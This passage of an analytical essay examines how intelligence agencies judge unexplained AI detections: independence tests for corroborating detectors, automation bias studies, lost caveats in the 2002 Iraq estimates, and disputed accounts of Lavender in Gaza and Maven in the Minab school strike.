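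The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, received copies in February 2003 and soon concluded that they were forgeries. One document dated a meeting Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday. The inspectorate's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were forged, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*. The CIA then recalled the foreign service's three reports.

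Analysts should have counted the separate origins of their evidence instead of the number of reports. Some of the evidence did have a separate origin. PBS (2004) reported Lord Butler's conclusion that Britain's claim about Iraq seeking uranium abroad was not based on the forged documents. But after discounting the forgeries and the reports that relied on them, the CIA no longer thought it had enough evidence that Iraq had sought the uranium.

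### Why unexplained detections make circular reporting harder to spot

The Niger documents contained names, dates and stamps that a careful reader could compare, but an unexplained detection gives the analyst only a label, a score and a location.

Suppose an agency's own model, an ally's model and a company's model all report a launcher on a forest road, with scores of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.79. Despite the different scores, the detections may not be independent, since all three developers could have started from the same base model and used the same commercial satellite image. If every model responded to tyre tracks in that image, the analyst has only one piece of evidence, and it is evidence of tyre tracks rather than of a launcher.

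Explanations could help here. If heat maps from all three models highlighted the tracks, the analyst would have a good reason to count the flags as one. Different heat maps would be less informative, because some methods produce maps that hardly depend on the model. Two models can also mistake the same crane for a launcher while responding to different parts of it.

A long chain of judgements can also make the original evidence hard to see. In 2002, American agencies assessed that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and might have stockpiled as much as 500 tons of agent. They relied largely on an earlier assessment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons, which was itself based largely on the presence of a particular kind of tanker truck. Readers of the final estimate could not tell how much it depended on the truck. If a model had identified the truck and nobody could say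 why, even an analyst who traced the judgement back to its origin would have found a score with no explanation.

### Testing whether two detections are independent

An analyst can start by looking for a different physical signal. An error caused by a shadow in a photograph will not recur in a radar image, a heat reading or a radio intercept. But the object itself may cause errors in both signals. A timber lorry is long and made of metal, so radar and optical models might both misidentify it, and an army can put radar reflectors on a decoy. The best second signal is one that the likely alternatives would not produce. Radio traffic from a missile unit would be stronger evidence against a timber lorry than a radar echo would, although an army could fake radio traffic too.

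Developers can also design detectors to share fewer errors. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) describes three ways to do this: using different algorithms, reducing the overlap in training data, and sharing few or no input features. With phone records, for example, one model might use only travel data and another only call data. The paper presents only the experiments that came closest to independence, so it shows that near-independence is possible but not that it is easy.

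Measures of independence can mislead when false alarms are rare. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) subtracts the rate of shared errors expected by chance from the rate observed in testing. The classifiers in its experiments scored around 0.01, which made them nearly independent, since identical classifiers with 60% accuracy would have scored 0.24. The launcher detectors with the 60% overlap both raise a false alarm on 0.6% of images without launchers, compared with 0.01% by chance, so they score 0.0059. They are far from independent despite this lower score, because two identical detectors with a 1% false alarm rate would score just 0.0099. Testers therefore need to compare the result with the highest value possible for the detectors they are testing.

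A more direct test, which needs no images of launchers, is to run the second detector on the first one's known false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, about 30,000 images without launchers would yield 300 false alarms. If the second detector flagged 180 of the 300, its agreement would be very weak evidence. If it flagged only three, the testers could be 95% confident that the true share of the first detector's false alarms that it also flags was below about 2.6%. A double flag in the example would then have at least a 26% chance of being correct, assuming that the detectors' misses were independent.

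Testers should test each condition separately. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* distinguishes judges that generally fail together from those that fail together on a vulnerable subgroup of cases. If only ten of the 300 false alarms came from snowy scenes, and the second detector repeated nine of those but no others, the overall overlap would be 3%, but the second detector's agreement in snow would be almost worthless.

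The agency should also record the origin of every detection, including the image, the sensor, the model version, the base model, the sources of the training images and labels, and any other model whose output it used. Software could then warn an analyst that two reports came from one satellite image, but it could not warn about a connection that a supplier had left out. Measuring how often two models make the same errors can reveal such a connection. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public statement linked the two models.

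### Whether a person must be able to interpret the second source

The British officials who asked for interpretable corroboration had a better reason than unfamiliarity with AI, since people and image networks tend to make different mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that image networks of a common type shared errors even more consistently than people did, and warned that combining such networks may therefore be less useful than hoped. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* found that people's errors resembled those of other people but not those of the networks. An analyst who examines the image may therefore be a more independent check than another network.

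This advantage comes from the difference in errors, not from the analyst's ability to give reasons, so some unusual models may offer part of it too. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that image generators adapted to classify pictures made errors more like people's than standard networks did, though their errors still differed considerably from people's.

An analyst who knows that a machine flagged an image is less independent when checking it. Hughes and colleagues describe the risk of anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first information they receive. In their example, an AI-derived report of an imminent attack continues to influence decision-makers after human analysts assess the risk as lower. An agency could reduce anchoring by mixing flagged images with unflagged ones and not telling the analyst which are flagged.

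Being able to read a source does not make it independent. Anyone could read the Niger documents, yet several governments treated copies of one forgery as separate evidence. By contrast, a radar model that repeated only three of 300 false alarms would provide corroboration even if nobody could explain its flags. Requiring evidence to be interpretable would therefore exclude the radar detection without excluding the forgery.

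The case for interpretable evidence is stronger when nobody has measured how often the detectors are wrong together, or when an enemy has adopted new decoys since the detectors were tested. An analyst with an intercept can ask who was speaking, how that person knew about the launchers, and whether a decoy would have led to the same conversation, but there is little to ask about two unexplained flags.

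Hughes and colleagues note that checking detections by hand could cancel out the speed gained by using AI. A second detector can reduce the number of images to check. At a minute per image, the first detector's 10,094 flags would take about 168 hours. An independent second detector would cut the list to about 190 images, which would take about three hours. One with a 60% overlap would leave about 6,090 images, which would take more than 100 hours. Either would also drop about five of the launchers that the first had found. Even a poor corroborator can therefore be useful for cueing, but an analyst who wants to base a reported judgement on two unexplained flags needs the pair's joint error rate, which is not in either model's test record.

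## Whether limits on use hold once a detection circulates

Limits on the use of flags prevent harm only if people keep to them, whether an analyst has one flag or two. A flag that an imagery analyst treats as a reason to look again can later be reported to a commander as a sighting. Analysts may trust the machine too much, editors may drop the caveat, and an army in a hurry may lift the limit.

### Automation bias and anchoring

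Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability deserves. It can lead an analyst to accept a wrong flag, or to overlook a launcher because the model did not flag it. Analysts can also anchor on the first information they receive, whatever its source. An analyst who sees a score of 0.93, then learns that only 70% of the model's flags on such roads are correct, may put the chance that this flag is correct at 85%, although nothing justifies the extra 15 points.

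Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice from machines. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from features such as the shape of the tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten further rounds to look at a partly hidden aircraft, and then gave an answer. In most of these rounds they next received advice and could change their answer. The survey attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

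People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people confident in AI before they have learned its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make analysts more credulous about AI.

However, many participants had good reason to change their answers when given advice, since they averaged 2.65 correct out of five in practice, barely better than tossing a coin. They committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which protected them from anchoring, whereas an imagery analyst usually sees the box and the score first. The experiment may therefore understate the problem.

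Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These figures include rounds with correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

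The cadets also gave more weight to whether the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the comparison group responded almost the same way to both. Military training may explain this difference, but the cadets were also better at the task and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. None of the cadets had to identify a real aircraft with lives at stake.

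### The lost caveats of 2002

An analyst who weighs a flag correctly may still have no control over how others describe it. In October 2002, the CIA published a white paper based on the agencies' classified estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

One judgement in the classified version began "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The white paper dropped "We assess that" and said the agents "probably" included mustard and sarin, so a reader could have concluded that production was certain and only the list of agents was in doubt. The white paper also left out an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's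 chemical stockpile, according to Global Policy Forum. The committee found that such changes had turned assessments into statements of fact and misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

The classified estimate was already more confident than its evidence allowed. It contained many caveats, but the committee found that it did not adequately explain the uncertainties to policymakers, according to the Arms Control Association. It was already hard to tell from the estimate that the judgement about renewed production relied on a tanker truck, and it was harder to tell from the white paper.

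A launcher detection could lose its caveat in the same way. An analyst might first report that about 70% of the model's flags on similar roads are correct. One editor might shorten this to "likely launcher" in a summary, and another to "launcher" on a briefing slide, both for the honest reason of saving space. If each of five editors had a 90% chance of keeping the caveat, it would reach the final reader only 59% of the time.

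### Lavender

The best-known allegation that an army stopped treating machine output as a cue concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) made the allegation, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli army disputed their account in statements to the magazine and in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024).

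| | Officers' account | Army's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | An AI program that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
| What a listed name means | At one stage, as many as 37,000 suspected militants, whom officers had to treat almost as approved targets | Not a confirmed operative whom the army may attack |
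| Check on alleged junior militants | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was a man | An independent examination by an analyst, and an assessment of each strike |
| Error rate | About 10% | None given |

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence research institute, notes that nobody can fully judge the disputed claims without access to the army's systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the report that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders accepted. But +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. That is hard to reconcile with the army's statement that it does not use AI to identify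 terrorist operatives, although the commander also said that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

If the officers' account is accurate, the army lifted the limit deliberately. They said Lavender had been an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved its general use. This would be an extreme application of the view that a tested record is enough to justify acting on a detection, because the action permitted was a strike.

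The record would not have supported that use. Even in a random sample of 300 names, 90% correct is compatible with a true figure of about 86% to 93%. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so affiliation with it did not make someone a fighter. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers. Officers said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, so the 90% figure would no longer have applied. At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 wrongly identified as militants, though the list is not a count of the people the army attacked.

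The check they described would have caught few of these errors. A reviewer might notice that a flagged person was a woman, but would approve a man who had been given a militant's old phone. One officer said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

### American strikes in Iraq and Iran

After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, the chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command said publicly that algorithms from Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, had helped identify targets. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, but the admission does not show that an algorithm caused it.

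Maven had a much larger role in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

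On that first day, a strike destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 175, and most of the dead were children. Klare cites a New York Times report that American investigators had found the United States responsible. But The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that the military had not officially accepted responsibility by September. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November.

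AI's part in the Minab school strike remains unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and outdated information. Both accounts could be true, since a system working from an old database could recommend a site that nobody had reclassified. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If so, the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

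The Minab school strike is weaker evidence about unexplained detections, because no report shows that an image model misidentified the school. The United States had also made deadly targeting errors before. Crootof (2026), writing in Lawfare, compares Minab with a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians.

### Making the limits harder to remove

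People who favour graduated use can reply that agencies could enforce limits better. A caveat written as a sentence is easy to delete, so an agency could store the caveat, the permitted use and the error rate with the detection. If an analyst tried to cite a detection marked "cue only" in a report, the software could block the citation until the analyst attached further evidence. The labels proposed in the Senate bill would also stay with targeting intelligence, but they would not include error rates.

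The West Point results suggest that trained readers would respond to a label about testing, but untrained readers may not respond enough. In the nine-country survey, people were more willing to follow an AI that was still in testing than a human analyst who was still in testing. An accuracy figure might be a clearer warning than "still in testing", provided that it applied to the conditions in which the detection was made. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, so a label with only the 60% figure would mislead someone looking at a snowy road. These figures are also old, and later versions of the system may do better.

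Requiring a second source helps only if that source can reveal the first one's errors. Semafor reported that reviewers who had only the outdated file on the Minab target would have had little reason to doubt it. Yet public information identified a school, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public maps and alert a person to any conflict. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such checks could catch another error like the one at Minab, but they also create a new risk of automation bias, because a reviewer who gets no alert may assume that the target is safe to strike.

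Reviewers also need time. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that military operators have an "exceedingly small" window for checking targets. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in rounds that gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. New systems can leave reviewers with even less time if agencies use them to cut staff. Kahn and colleagues cite an American army corps that used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of an earlier targeting cell of more than 2,000. An agency that makes such cuts may have nobody available to spend ten minutes checking a doubtful image.

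Analysts could spend some of that time making an independent first judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the designs that best counter automation bias make users engage critically with a machine's output and verify it. An analyst could write down what is visible on the forest road before the software shows the label "missile launcher".

### Testing the reviewers

The known cases that an agency plants among its normal images can also show whether review is working. They should include real launchers as well as false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would appear perfect.

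The earlier model with a false alarm rate of 0.01% produced about 195 flags, 95 of which showed launchers. The table shows how three reviewers would change that list.

| Real launchers approved | False alarms approved | Share of approved flags that show launchers | Launchers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 60% | 10% | 85% | 38 |

The first reviewer barely improves on the model's own 49%, yet every flag on the approved list could be labelled "reviewed by an analyst". Planted cases would quickly identify such a reviewer. They are less useful for measuring a good reviewer precisely, because someone who rejects 18 of 20 planted false alarms might reject only 72% of false alarms in the long run.

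Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who expects a false detection every day may examine every flag more closely. But this is an inference from other tasks, and an agency would need to check that the planted flags did not simply teach analysts to recognise fakes.

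Later scoring would show whether the whole process works. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Such checks can be slow, as they were after Minab. An officer submitted a first version of the Pentagon's investigation in April, but Central Command had held on to it since, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. The war continued, with Maven in use and no public finding about what had gone wrong.

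There is little direct evidence that any of these safeguards work in intelligence agencies. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, explains why. Few military staff are free to take part in controlled tests, so studies may be too small to give statistically significant results. Analysts also rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently.

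### When people trust machines too little

Warnings about automation bias can encourage the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Petrov was right to distrust his satellites, but a general habit of distrusting machines would not have helped the *Vincennes* crew.

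It is hard to tell how common this mistake is. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. But only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so these figures would mean people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figures seem to include rounds in which a participant's first answer was already right, so there was nothing to change. The hotel-review experiment, in which participants usually overruled a more accurate system, is better evidence.

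Distrust does the most damage in cueing, where ignoring a correct flag may mean that nobody ever looks at the launcher. An agency that required a second source and a written justification before every second look would therefore misplace its safeguards. When reviewers check detections for a report, the agency should also count the detections they discard. The suspicious reviewer in the table forwarded a list that was 85% correct, but discarded 38 launchers that the model had found.
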